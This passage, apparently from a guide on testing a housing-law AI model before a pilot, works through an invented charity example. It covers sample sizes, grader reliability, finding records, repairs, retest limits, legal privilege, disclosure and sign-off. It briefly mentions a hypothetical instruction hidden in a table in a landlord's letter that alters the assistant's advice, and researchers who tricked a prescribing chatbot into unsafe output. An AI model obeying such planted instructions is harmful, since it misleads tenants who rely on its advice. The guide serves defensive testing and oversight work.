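A developer short of questions may offer to ask 60 of them five times each and report 300 answers. But if the assistant gets a question wrong once, it is more likely to get it wrong again, so the extra answers provide less new evidence. The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect,

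1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 when the answers are unrelated to 1 when they always succeed or fail together. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 300 answers are then worth about 71 separate questions, so the 240 repeats added about as much evidence as 11 new questions.

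Reworded questions raise the same problem. If the testers wrote 30 questions and ten versions of each, a correlation of 0.1 between results for versions of the same question would make the 300 tests equivalent to about 158 independent ones. Kaur treats such figures as approximations and advises against putting them into the exact formula for the upper bound, which assumes a whole number of independent trials. A statistician can model the groups directly. The charity avoids the problem by asking 300 different questions once each, in new sessions.

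Published results often omit what a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report omits how many of those were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that failed but not the share of responses, which is what a user would experience.

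The rule for counting repeats can also change the result. Suppose 2 per cent of answers contain a serious error. If a question fails when any of its five answers contains one, and the errors are independent, nearly 10 per cent of questions will fail. The charity counts each answer separately because a tenant will normally get only one.

Repeats are still useful for checking consistency, as in Resaro's LawNet AI test. The charity's testers repeat a failed question to see whether the fault appears every time or only occasionally, and they leave those repeats out of the count.

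### Choosing the number in advance

The number of test questions should depend on the decision the tests will inform. In a post summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French national AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what that decision is and which results would change the next step. It also suggests starting with light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

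The charity requires the upper bound on the rate of serious legal errors to be below 2 per cent. The table shows how many errors each test size allows under that rule, and how often two fairly good systems would pass.

| Questions | Serious errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 47% |
| 236 | 1 | 32% | 67% |
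| 300 | 1 | 20% | 56% |
| 313 | 2 | 39% | 79% |
| 600 | 6 | 61% | 97% |

A system whose true rate of serious errors is 2 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing any one of these tests. The smaller tests are no easier for such a system to pass, but they fail many good systems. With 149 questions, a system with a true rate of 0.5 per cent is more likely to fail than to pass.

Three hundred questions is a poor choice. It allows only one error, the same as 236 questions, but gives more chances for errors to occur, and another 13 questions would have allowed a second. The charity chose 300 because it is a round number and fits the rule of three neatly. Anyone planning a test should work out a table like this before the lawyers start writing questions.

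The extra questions add grading time. If a lawyer needs ten minutes per answer, grading 300 answers takes 50 hours. The charity has two lawyers grade each answer, so 300 questions would take 100 hours of lawyers' time and 600 would take 200.

Comparing two versions takes far more prompts than checking one version against a limit. Kaur calculates that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent requires about 3,679 prompts per version. When the charity retests a repaired assistant, it may be able to show that the new version meets the limit, but probably not that the new version fails less often overall than the old one.

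### When two lawyers disagree

The upper bound accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for mistakes in grading. With only one error to spare, a single misjudged answer can decide the result. The charity's lawyers therefore grade every answer separately, without seeing each other's grades, the retrieved passages or any automated score. The measurement specialist shuffles the answers so that a run of bad ones doesn't affect how the next one is graded.

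In the invented test, one lawyer marks three of the 300 answers as serious errors and the other marks two. Only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 297 of the 300 answers, or 99 per cent, which sounds excellent. But when errors are so rare, two people marking answers at random at the same rates would agree about 98.35 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

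(99 − 98.35) ÷ (100 − 98.35) ≈ 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The charity also reports the counts, because "four answers marked, one by both lawyers" is easier for a director to understand.

The lawyers then discuss the three disputed answers with the statute in front of them. They agree that one contains a serious error and that the other two could delay a tenant but not deprive them of a right. This brings the final count of serious errors to two. The record includes the original grades and the reasons for each change. The lawyers had agreed beforehand to count an answer as a serious error if they still disagreed about it after discussion. Without such a rule, they might have settled a dispute based on how it would affect whether the assistant passed.

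One lawyer missed an error that the other found, so there may be others that both missed. The charity can roughly estimate how many from the answers with known errors that it mixes in. If each lawyer misses three in ten of these errors, independently of the other, both will miss about one in eleven. In practice they will tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the charity counts the planted errors that both missed.

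### Correcting an automated grader

Grading with another language model costs much less than paying lawyers, but the model makes mistakes too. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it leaves alone. If π is the true error rate, the share of answers it flags is

flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models used as graders:

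π = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an automated grader flags 8 per cent of the assistant's answers as containing a legal error of any severity. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.97, the estimated true error rate is (0.08 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 6.5 per cent. In 1,000 answers, about 65 would contain errors and 935 would be sound. The grader would correctly flag 52 of the 65 and wrongly flag 28 of the 935, for a total of 80.

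Nobody knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a group of answers that people have also graded, and includes the uncertainty in those estimates in the confidence interval. If the true specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the 6.5 per cent would become 4.0 per cent, and if it were 0.99, it would become 8.9 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

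Estimating a grader's specificity even to within two percentage points takes a fairly large calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The second result gives a specificity of 0.968, but with only 94 cases its standard error is nearly two percentage points. The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the grader's error rates were the same for comparisons between two human reviewers, which the calibration set did not include.

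This assumption can fail when the system under test changes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a constructed example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80 per cent of each system's answers. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, one appears to fail 60 per cent of the time and the other 46 per cent. If the charity's developer replaces the language model, the lawyers have to check the grader again on the new model's answers.

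*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader used on AI agents that handle transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported a failure rate of zero for one batch. Without independent human grading, a zero from such a grader cannot put an upper limit on the true rate.

Automated grading would not work for the charity's main count, even with the correction. If two of 300 answers contain serious errors, a grader with a specificity of 0.97 would raise about nine false alarms and might miss one of the two. The lawyers would have to check every flagged answer and still would not know what the grader had missed. The testers instead use automated grading during the search, to pick out answers for a lawyer to read from the responses to thousands of reworded questions. A failure missed at that stage leaves them with one less lead to follow, but does not distort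 the published rate.

### The assistant's score

The assistant made two serious legal errors in 300 answers, a rate of about 0.7 per cent. To find the upper bound, the measurement specialist looks for the failure rate at which 300 questions would produce two or fewer errors only 5 per cent of the time. The three terms are the chances of no errors, one error and two errors:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ + 300*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ + 44,850*p*²(1 − *p*)²⁹⁸ = 0.05

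The upper bound is about 2.1 per cent, so the assistant fails the charity's 2 per cent rule. At the observed rate, the pilot's 4,000 answers would contain about 27 serious errors before the solicitor's review. At the upper bound, they would contain about 83, slightly more than the 80 the charity said it could tolerate.

The assistant may meet the limit, and the developer will probably point out that 0.7 per cent is well below 2 per cent, but the test has not shown this with the confidence that the charity asked for. The same result would pass at 90 per cent confidence, where the upper bound is about 1.8 per cent, so the charity has to fix the confidence level in advance along with the limit. Many statistical programs report a two-sided 95 per cent interval by default. Its upper end here is about 2.4 per cent, so using it would apply a stricter test than the charity's rule requires.

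The charity's plan said 300 questions, so the director records a failure, even if someone points out that two errors in 313 would have passed and suggests asking 13 more. One extension would do little harm if the plan had included it. But people who extend the test after two errors will be tempted to extend it again after three, which would require 386 questions, and each extension gives an assistant that is over the limit another chance to pass. Any further test will use a repaired version and new questions.

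## Reporting, repairing and retesting

In the invented example, the assistant failed its test because two of its 300 answers contained serious legal errors. One cited a tribunal decision that does not exist, and the other misled a tenant about how long she had to challenge an eviction notice. Both counted equally against the 2 per cent limit, but whoever repairs them needs much more detail about each error than the count provides.

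### What goes into a finding

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. By that definition a wrong answer is a symptom of a flaw, so testers also have to describe the conditions that produced it.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a commercial-style platform that automatically turns attacks into findings. Each finding contains a severity grade, a score, the prompt and response, the attack method and a link to the full conversation. A legal team can copy most of these fields, but not the severity grade. That grade depends partly on how fully the system complied with an attacker's goal, and the tenant who asked about her deadline was not attacking the system. The findings also lack the retrieved passages, the correct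 law and the name of the person who must make the repair.

The charity's testers write these two records. All the details are invented, and a real record would name people instead of giving their roles.

| Field | Invented case | Missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| System version | 2.3, with the corpus of 1 September | 2.3, with the corpus of 1 September |
| Input | "can he chuck me out for moaning about the damp" | "got the eviction letter today when do i need to do something by" |
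| Retrieved passages | The section on retaliatory eviction; no tribunal decisions | The old leaflet, ranked first; the amended section, ranked fourth |
| Output | Correctly answers no, but cites *Pellow v Marchgate Homes* | "Try to challenge within 14 days. The tribunal accepts challenges for up to 28 days." |
| Correct law and source | The section alone settles the point; two case databases have no such decision | 14 days from receipt, and later only in exceptional cases (amended section) |
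| Frequency over repeats | 2 of 20 answers cited a nonexistent case | 9 of 20 answers offered 28 days |
| Affected users | Anyone who relies on the case at the tribunal; roughly 13 answers in the pilot | Tenants facing eviction; roughly 24 answers in the pilot |
| Severity | Serious, repair second | Serious, repair first |
| Likely cause | The model named a case although it had received none | The search supplied a superseded leaflet |
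| Owner | Developer's lead engineer | Charity's corpus editor, with the developer's search engineer |
| Deadline | Before the retest | Leaflet out of the live service the same day; search repaired before the retest |

The estimate of 13 answers is based on one error in 300, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The figure of 24 comes from the separate set of 40 deadline questions. The stated cause is the testers' best guess from the logs, and the developer may dispute it.

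### Why the deadline ranks higher

The scope's severity scale grades a fault by what a person could lose. Both of these faults are serious, since a nonexistent case could mislead a tribunal. The lawyers decide which to repair first by comparing the consequences, whether anyone can reverse them, how likely they are, and how likely a human reviewer is to notice the error in time.

The tenant who asked about the damp got the right advice. The invented case does harm only if somebody relies on it, and a solicitor who searches for the name will find within a minute that it does not exist. If it did reach the tribunal, the solicitor could withdraw it and apologise. That would be embarrassing and might lead to disciplinary action, but the tenant would probably keep her home.

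The deadline answer is more dangerous than the invented case because it is nearly right. It mentions 14 days, has a helpful tone and is based on a real document, but a tenant who acts on day 20 has probably lost her chance to challenge the notice. Both of the charity's lawyers, grading separately, marked the invented case as a serious error. Only one marked the deadline answer, because the other saw "14 days" and moved on. A solicitor with five minutes could also miss the error, since a housing lawyer missed it with a reference answer beside her. One missed answer is weak evidence, so the testers add both kinds of error to the altered answers they use to test the solicitor's review. DLA Piper also regards near-truths as a subtler problem than made-up cases, which get more attention.

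The order could change at another firm. If its system drafts court documents late at night, an invented case might reach a judge before anyone looks it up.

Some organisations score consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A typing error in every answer (1 × 5) then gets the same score as a rare error that causes someone to lose their home (5 × 1). The charity's lawyers instead write a sentence on each consideration, which takes longer but lets the director see why they chose the order.

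### Repairing the cause

The most urgent repair concerns people the live service has already misled. Changing the software would not help them, so the charity's solicitor searches the service's logs for answers that gave 28 days and telephones every tenant who may still have time to challenge a notice.

The other repairs depend on the cause:

- **Corpus.** The editor withdraws the leaflet and looks for translations, scanned copies and saved summaries with the same text.
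- **Retriever.** The developer attaches to each passage the dates between which its law applied, and the search leaves out passages that do not apply to the user's notice. Filtering by today's date would be simpler, but would give the wrong law to a tenant whose notice arrived before the amendment.
- **Instructions.** The developer tells the model to name only cases that appear in the retrieved passages, and to copy time limits word for word. This is quick and cheap, but the model may not always obey.
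- **Interface.** The page shows the deadline, its source and the source's date above the rest of the answer, where the solicitor will see them.
- **Staff procedure.** The solicitor opens the source for every deadline and works out the date herself. This uses up some of her five minutes, so it should back up the other repairs, not replace them.

A developer in a hurry may instead add a stock answer for the exact question that failed. That will fix the answer to that question, but the system may still fail when another tenant words it differently.

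A repair can also cause a new fault. DLA Piper has seen cases where slight changes in how a model frames information turned a general statement into something a reader could take as medical advice. It recommends testing at regular milestones, whether or not a technical change "should" affect the system's behaviour. The charity therefore tests all of the repaired assistant, now version 2.4.

### Old questions and new ones

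*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning a selection of successful attacks into reproducible tests and rerunning them after later changes. The charity does this with every question that produced a fault. If the testers used only new questions, they might by chance miss a fault that appears in one answer in ten.

The old questions are not enough either, because the developer has studied them. New ones show whether the repair works for other wordings.

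The testers start with the damp question. Version 2.3 cited a nonexistent case in about a tenth of its answers, so even an unchanged system would give 20 clean answers in a row about 12 per cent of the time. They therefore ask the question 60 times, which reduces that chance to about 0.2 per cent, and see no invented case. They then repeat the 40 original deadline questions and ask 40 new ones. None of the answers gives 28 days. If the repair had done nothing and the two sets were equally hard, there would be about a 1 per cent chance of six failures in the original test and none in the new set. The confidentiality tests produce no disclosure in either version.

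The lawyers have meanwhile written 300 new questions in the same proportions as before. Version 2.4 makes one serious error, telling a lodger that she has 14 days although lodgers have less. By the same calculation as in the first test, one error in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent. That is below the charity's 2 per cent limit, so the assistant passes.

The fall from two errors to one could easily be luck. If the true rate had stayed at two in 300, the retest would still have produced one error or none about 40 per cent of the time. The evidence for the improvement on deadlines is much stronger. The lodger's answer gets its own finding record, and the director must decide what to do about it before the pilot.

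### No testing until it passes

If the true rate of serious errors were exactly 2 per cent, the assistant would have about a 1.7 per cent chance of passing a 300-question test that allowed one such error. If the developer could order ten of these tests and show the director only the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to about 15 per cent. This could happen without any cheating, since each new attempt could follow a small change that everybody sincerely expected to help.

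The charity sets this rule before the repairs begin, though it should have been in the original scope:

- Each version gets one counted test, and nobody may stop it early or extend it.
- A new version qualifies for another test only if it contains a repair to a documented cause.
- Every counted test uses new questions, with the number and the pass mark fixed beforehand.
- The report gives the result of every counted test, failures included.
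- There may be three counted tests at most. After a third failure, the charity abandons this pilot.

The limit is three tests because an assistant with a true rate of 2 per cent has just under a 5 per cent chance of passing at least one of them, which matches the confidence the charity asked for at the start. A fourth test would raise that chance above 6 per cent. The developer may test its own copy as often as it likes with its own questions, because those results do not count.

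### Privilege and candid findings

A report that lists serious errors could help a tenant sue. Legal privilege may let the charity keep it secret, and there is a respectable argument for trying. In a 2018 case about documents from a mining company's internal investigation, the English Court of Appeal warned that without protection "the temptation might well be not to investigate at all", according to Legal Futures' *CA upholds role of privilege in company investigations*. The same temptation could arise with red-teaming. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke point out in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that good testing leaves a long paper trail, which gives companies a reason not to write things down. A tester who expects only the client's lawyers to read a finding may also be blunter about its cause.

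How far privilege protects a report depends on the country. The main court decisions concern data breaches and corporate investigations, so applying them to a pre-pilot test takes some guesswork.

**United States.** Eichen and colleagues, who are practising lawyers, think privilege would probably cover a red-team that counsel directs in order to advise on legal compliance, though no court had ruled directly on this when they wrote. They recommend separate teams for legal and business testing. The retailer Target used separate teams after a data breach, and a court protected the investigation its lawyers had directed. By contrast, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Capital One Court Rejects Work Product Protection* explains that a court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's breach report, partly because an existing contract already called for such work and the bank had shared the report with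 many non-legal staff, auditors and regulators. The court did not order the bank to produce related materials, which might still have been protected, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*. Courts have recently begun to protect AI prompts and outputs prepared for litigation, but Spencer Fane's *Courts begin shielding AI prompts and outputs from discovery* warns that the analysis changes when the outputs serve business decisions or regulatory compliance, both of which a pilot involves.

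In England and Wales, litigation privilege covers documents prepared mainly for adversarial litigation that is under way or contemplated, as Pinsent Masons explains. A charity deciding whether to start a pilot will seldom meet that test unless a tenant has already threatened to sue. Legal advice privilege does not require litigation, but the courts take a narrow view of who counts as the client. The Court of Appeal left that view in place in 2018 with apparent reluctance, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal decision in ENRC* (2018). Legal advice privilege therefore probably would not cover an outside tester's report.

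After a cyber-attack, the Australian health insurer Medibank had its solicitors hire Deloitte under a letter stating that the dominant purpose was to help them give legal advice. In *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia left in place a ruling that three of the resulting reports were not privileged. The judges accepted that Medibank wanted legal advice, but it had also told investors that the review would help it learn from the attack, discussed the scope with its regulator, and built the review into its board's oversight. One of the reports dealt specifically with compliance with a regulatory standard. The court refused to give the wording of a solicitor's letter "talismanic significance". According to Hall & Wilcox's *Privilege after a cyber attack*, the earlier ruling upheld privilege for narrower reports and communications from other consultants.

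In 2024, an Ontario court rejected similar privilege claims by the laboratory company LifeLabs. BLG (2024) reports that the court held that privilege does not cover facts a company has a statutory duty to disclose, and that copying in a lawyer does not make a document privileged. The privacy commissioners had completed their report on the LifeLabs breach in June 2020, but the company's claims delayed its publication for four years. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Commissioners publish 2020 investigation report into LifeLabs privacy breach* announces the release.

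A formal red-team before a regulated pilot resembles Medibank's review more than Target's protected one, because the director needs the findings to make a decision, the developer needs them to make repairs, and the regulator may have helped to shape the exercise. Privilege would also make the findings harder to use. Eichen and colleagues advise sharing privileged findings only with staff who need them to address the legal risks, and consider it safest to give regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible. But the corpus editor and the caseworkers need the findings too, and a regulator cannot supervise a pilot properly on evidence it has not seen. Privilege would not hide the facts anyway. In the United States, an opposing lawyer can still ask employees what the system does, even if they learned it from a privileged report.

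The charity therefore expects to disclose the red-team report. It separately asks an outside lawyer whether it is liable to tenants whom the live service has already misled, and keeps that advice confidential. A company already facing a lawsuit could reasonably put more of the work under its lawyers' direction. Both organisations should record every repair because, according to a lawyer at the conference TechTarget covered, regulators will ask for the documents and want to know what was done about each finding.

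### Who receives the results

ISED distinguishes three audiences for an evaluation: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer or owner. The charity's arrangements are similar.

| Document | Who receives it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Director, trustees, solicitor, supervising authority | Working attack texts, which stay in the restricted annex |
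| Finding records | The owner of each repair, and the developer | Questions reserved for later tests |
| Raw records | Lead tester and a named custodian at the charity; later testers and the authority on request | Nothing |
| Public summary | Tenants and anyone else | Attack methods and details of open security weaknesses |

The full report includes the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that the type of risk named in the instructions affected the results about as much as the choice of model did. Without the instructions, readers cannot tell whether the testers found few faults because the system is safe or because they searched narrowly.

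The raw records should include every attempt, including uneventful ones. In January 2026 a US judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million anonymised chat logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company had wanted to hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. An organisation that keeps only its favourable transcripts may have trouble explaining why the others are missing. The charity's records are easier to hand over because its client files are synthetic.

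Other organisations may have the same fault. *FLARE-AI* notes that recipients of flaw reports do not normally pass them on, so the finder has to tell each affected party. The charity sends the deadline finding to the leaflet's publisher and asks the developer which other advice services use the same search.

### What the public summary can say

The charity's invented summary reads:

> An outside team asked version 2.3 of our assistant 300 questions. Two answers contained errors that could have led a tenant to lose a right or misled a tribunal, so that version failed our test. After repairs, version 2.4 made one such error in answering 300 new questions and passed. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per cent. We paid the testers, and they did not examine real client files.

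Nothing in it would help an attacker. The charity can be just as open about the old 28-day limit, because tenants need the warning and a hostile landlord would gain little from it.

Security weaknesses need to be reported with more care. Suppose the testers found that an instruction hidden in a table in a landlord's letter could change the assistant's advice. Until the developer repaired the weakness, the summary could say that the assistant may misread uploaded letters and that a solicitor reads each letter herself, but it should not mention tables. The charity would also set a date for publishing the details, because without one they tend to stay secret.

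Eichen and colleagues warn that in the United States a summary may waive privilege over the findings behind it. In the Medibank case, the Australian judges thought that general public statements about findings and recommendations had not waived privilege, though the outcome did not depend on the point. An organisation that operates in both countries should show any summary to its lawyers before publishing it.

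## Deciding on the pilot: sign-off, conditions and stop rules

In the invented example, version 2.4 of the housing-law assistant has passed its test, with one serious legal error in 300 answers and an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on the rate of such errors. The charity's director still has to decide whether to start the pilot, because the pass means only that the assistant met a limit the charity set beforehand. The director also needs to know whether the charity can staff the review, whether tenants would be better off, and whether anyone would notice if the assistant got worse in week six.

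### Three signatures

Three people sign the decision, each for something they are in a position to know.

The lead tester attests to the version tested, the number of questions, the access the team had, the results, and anything the team could not assess. For example, the tester could write, "We found one serious legal error in 300 answers from version 2.4, and we did not examine real client files." The tester could not defend a claim that version 2.4 is suitable for tenants, because suitability depends on how many errors the charity is prepared to tolerate.

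The system's manager, here the charity's head of digital services, attests to the repairs. She confirms that the old leaflet and its copies are gone, that the search takes account of dates, and that the version about to go live is the one the testers tested. The developer may have improved something in the fortnight since the retest, so she compares the version records and puts the old failed questions to the live system herself.

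The director, as accountable owner, accepts or refuses the residual risk, the risk that remains after the repairs and safeguards. The solicitor cannot sign off on this risk because she would be vouching for her own reviewing.

If a combined report has only one signature at the end, everyone involved can assume that somebody else checked the difficult part. The charity therefore requires a different person for each signature. In an organisation with few staff, a trustee could be the accountable owner.

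### What a regulator's permission adds

A regulator is unlikely to accept the risk of a pilot for the deployer, in effect, though some deployers hope it will. Utah has published much of the paperwork for a health pilot that shows why. In that pilot, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for such trials under a scheme separate from Utah's legal sandbox. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

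Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months. In return, Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It must also report every month how many renewals the system accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed. Either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time.

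The agreement is expressly not an endorsement or approval, and Doctronic may not advertise it without the AI office's written consent. Harmed patients can still sue the company. The directors of the AI office and the licensing division signed the agreement with Doctronic's chief executive, but it has no signature line for a tester.

Security researchers at Mindgard got Doctronic's system to produce unsafe medical output and said the flaws persisted after they warned the company in January, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms in a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that an outside red-team report identified potential vulnerabilities. The office believes the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. Doctronic's co-founder told MedCity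 News (2026) that unsafe text from a chatbot does not authorise a prescription.

He has a point, since the pilot excludes new prescriptions and controlled drugs. But his argument relies on the safeguards that come after the chatbot, so it needs evidence from tests of those safeguards. A law firm with a similar finding should ask its testers to send manipulated answers to the human reviewer and count how many get through. It should also be wary of reassurance about typical users. The charity has to protect tenants from the violent former partner in its scope, even though he is not a typical user.

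### Should testers have a veto?

Utah's pilot also shows what can happen when experts object but have no veto. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live, and strongly recommended suspending it immediately. The state refused the next day, arguing that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state also said that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch, but KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) points out that the state's response did not give their overall conclusions.

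Although the board had not tested the system, a red team can end up in the same position. The argument for giving testers a veto is that the director wants the pilot, may have raised money for it, and will tend to interpret ambiguous findings optimistically. If the testers can only advise, a serious objection may end up in an appendix.

Testers look for what can go wrong, and nobody asks them to weigh what tenants lose by waiting. They would be blamed for a disaster and get little credit for a successful pilot, so a cautious tester with a veto might block pilots too often. The veto would also give the developer much more reason to press for a lenient testing firm. And a director who could say that the testers had not objected would find it easier to avoid responsibility for her own decision.

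The case against a general veto seems stronger, but it does nothing about the hopeful director. The charity therefore gives its testers narrower powers:

- The scope's two rules, on serious errors and on disclosures, bind the director. If the assistant breaks either one, she cannot start the pilot.
- The lead tester may refuse to sign if the record is incomplete or the live version is not the one the team tested. Without that signature there is no pilot.
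- The lead tester may attach a written objection on any subject. It goes to the trustees and the supervising authority, and the director must answer it in writing before the first tenant logs in.

Utah's AI office has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doing this before the launch would probably have been easier.

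### Compared with whom?

The director could judge the assistant against a competent lawyer, an existing advice service or no help at all. The law firm Linklaters raises the question of what to compare legal AI with, noting that human lawyers are slow and expensive and can still get the answer wrong. It adds that people often hold AI to a higher standard than humans, as they do with driverless cars.

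There is a good case for the lawyer's standard. A tenant who loses her home because of a mistake loses just as much whether a lawyer or an AI system made it, and a fluent answer gives her no reason to trust it less. But error rates for lawyers answering everyday housing questions are hard to find, so a deployer may have to measure them. Partnership on AI and Resaro describe a similar comparison for a system that sorts chest X-rays. Before a first pilot at a local clinic, evaluators compared the system's accuracy with a practising radiologist's. The paper gives no figures, and one radiologist is a weak baseline, but a charity could use the same method.

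The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers the second comparison, with existing services, when it examines whether Doctronic's system should need access to a patient's electronic health record. It weighs the advantages of access against the information that clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Comparing AI with existing services avoids demanding more from it than from people. But ordinary practice may be poor, and one system can repeat the same mistake to everybody who uses it, whereas 50 advisers would probably make different ones.

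Comparing the assistant with no help is a weak test because almost any system would pass, even though many people never see a lawyer. Bad advice can also be worse than none. A tenant who might have telephoned the tribunal on the second day may wait too long if the assistant wrongly tells her that she has 28 days.

Agreement with a human does not prove quality. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended in the Utah pilot's first five months. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The 97 per cent figure is generous because it gives the system two chances of approval. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. The other 9 per cent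 are not known errors, since the second physician usually disagreed with the first one's request for more information.

The charity's 400 tenants are already its clients, and a caseworker already checks the assistant's answers for them, so the fairest comparison is with the present service. To test caseworkers alone, the charity could have them answer the same 300 questions without the assistant and ask the outside lawyers to grade their answers. Suppose the caseworkers made nine serious errors and the assistant made one. If both were equally good, a result this favourable to the assistant would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. If the caseworkers made three serious errors instead, the figure would be about 31 per cent, so the difference could easily be luck.

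The director uses these comparisons to judge what tenants would lose if she delayed the pilot, but not to relax the 2 per cent limit, because a tenant given the wrong date is no better off if someone else might also have given it to her.

### What the decision-maker reads

In 2026, weeks before a state election, the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg wanted to launch a RAG chatbot to answer the public's questions about crime statistics. It had previously published the statistics as a PDF of several hundred pages. Resaro tested the chatbot on twelve quality indicators covering factual accuracy, robustness, safety, security and efficiency. It rated each from A to E, using language meant for non-technical readers.

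According to Partnership on AI and Resaro, these levels were the core of the recommendation to the minister. Ministry staff separately examined individual tests, down to single prompts, to find the chatbot's limits and judge whether they mattered.

This seems a sensible way to divide the reading. At the charity, the director reads a two-page summary and the solicitor reads every serious or moderate finding. The director should still read a few failed answers in full, because she will learn much less about the danger from a rate of 0.7 per cent than from the answer that offered a tenant both deadlines.

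The tester wrote the paper on the German test. It reports that the results gave the minister a solid basis for the decision and that the chatbot has since performed as expected. It does not give the overall results or mention any minimum level the ministry had set beforehand, so a reader cannot tell whether a poor level for prompt injection, for example, would have stopped the launch. The chatbot's answers were also easier to check than answers about housing law, because a single published report contained the correct ones.

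### Four possible decisions

| Decision | Evidence for it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The system meets every preset rule, reviewers catch enough errors at the pilot's speed, and no serious finding is open | Version 2.4, if it had made no error about lodgers and the review had raised no doubts |
| Proceed with conditions | The system meets every preset rule, and a named person can contain each remaining fault without changing the tested system | Version 2.4 as it is |
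| Delay | A repair or a missing piece of evidence could change the decision, and someone is responsible for it by a set date | Version 2.3 after its failed test |
| Refuse | The risk is above the limit and no affordable repair or safeguard would reduce it enough, or the pilot offers users too little benefit | A third failed test, or a leak between clients that nobody can trace |

People who do not want to say "delay" are often tempted to say "proceed with conditions". A condition is real only if somebody can check it, as with "no answer goes out until the solicitor has read it" but not "the developer will continue to improve accuracy". A delay with no date or list of missing evidence is really a refusal, and the developer would be better off knowing that.

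### The charity's decision

The pilot would produce about 4,000 answers. The upper bound of 1.6 per cent (1.57 before rounding) allows about 63 serious errors, though at the rate the testers observed there would be about 13. The number that reach tenants is

answers × error rate × (1 − share of errors the solicitor catches)

| Share caught | Errors reaching tenants, observed rate | Errors reaching tenants, upper bound |
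|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 | about 6 |
| 87% | about 2 | about 8 |
| 50% | about 7 | about 31 |

When the charity wrote its scope, it was willing to accept up to eight serious errors reaching tenants. If the number of serious errors is at the upper bound, the solicitor has to catch at least 87 per cent of them to stay within that limit.

The testers have measured how well the solicitor catches errors (these results are again invented). They gave her 200 answers to review at five minutes each, 40 of them altered to contain a serious error. She caught 36, or 90 per cent, and three of the four she missed were wrong dates. With a sample this small, her true rate could be as low as about 79 per cent, and about 13 of the 63 errors would then reach tenants. That estimate combines two pessimistic figures that are unlikely both to be right. However, she may catch a smaller share of errors in the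 pilot, because she knew she was being tested and will have to keep up the same standard for 12 weeks.

The director decides to proceed with conditions. The main one is that a second housing lawyer reads every answer about the time limit for challenging an eviction. There will be about 160 such answers, or 13 a week, so the second reading takes just over an hour a week. It checks for the error tenants are least able to undo.

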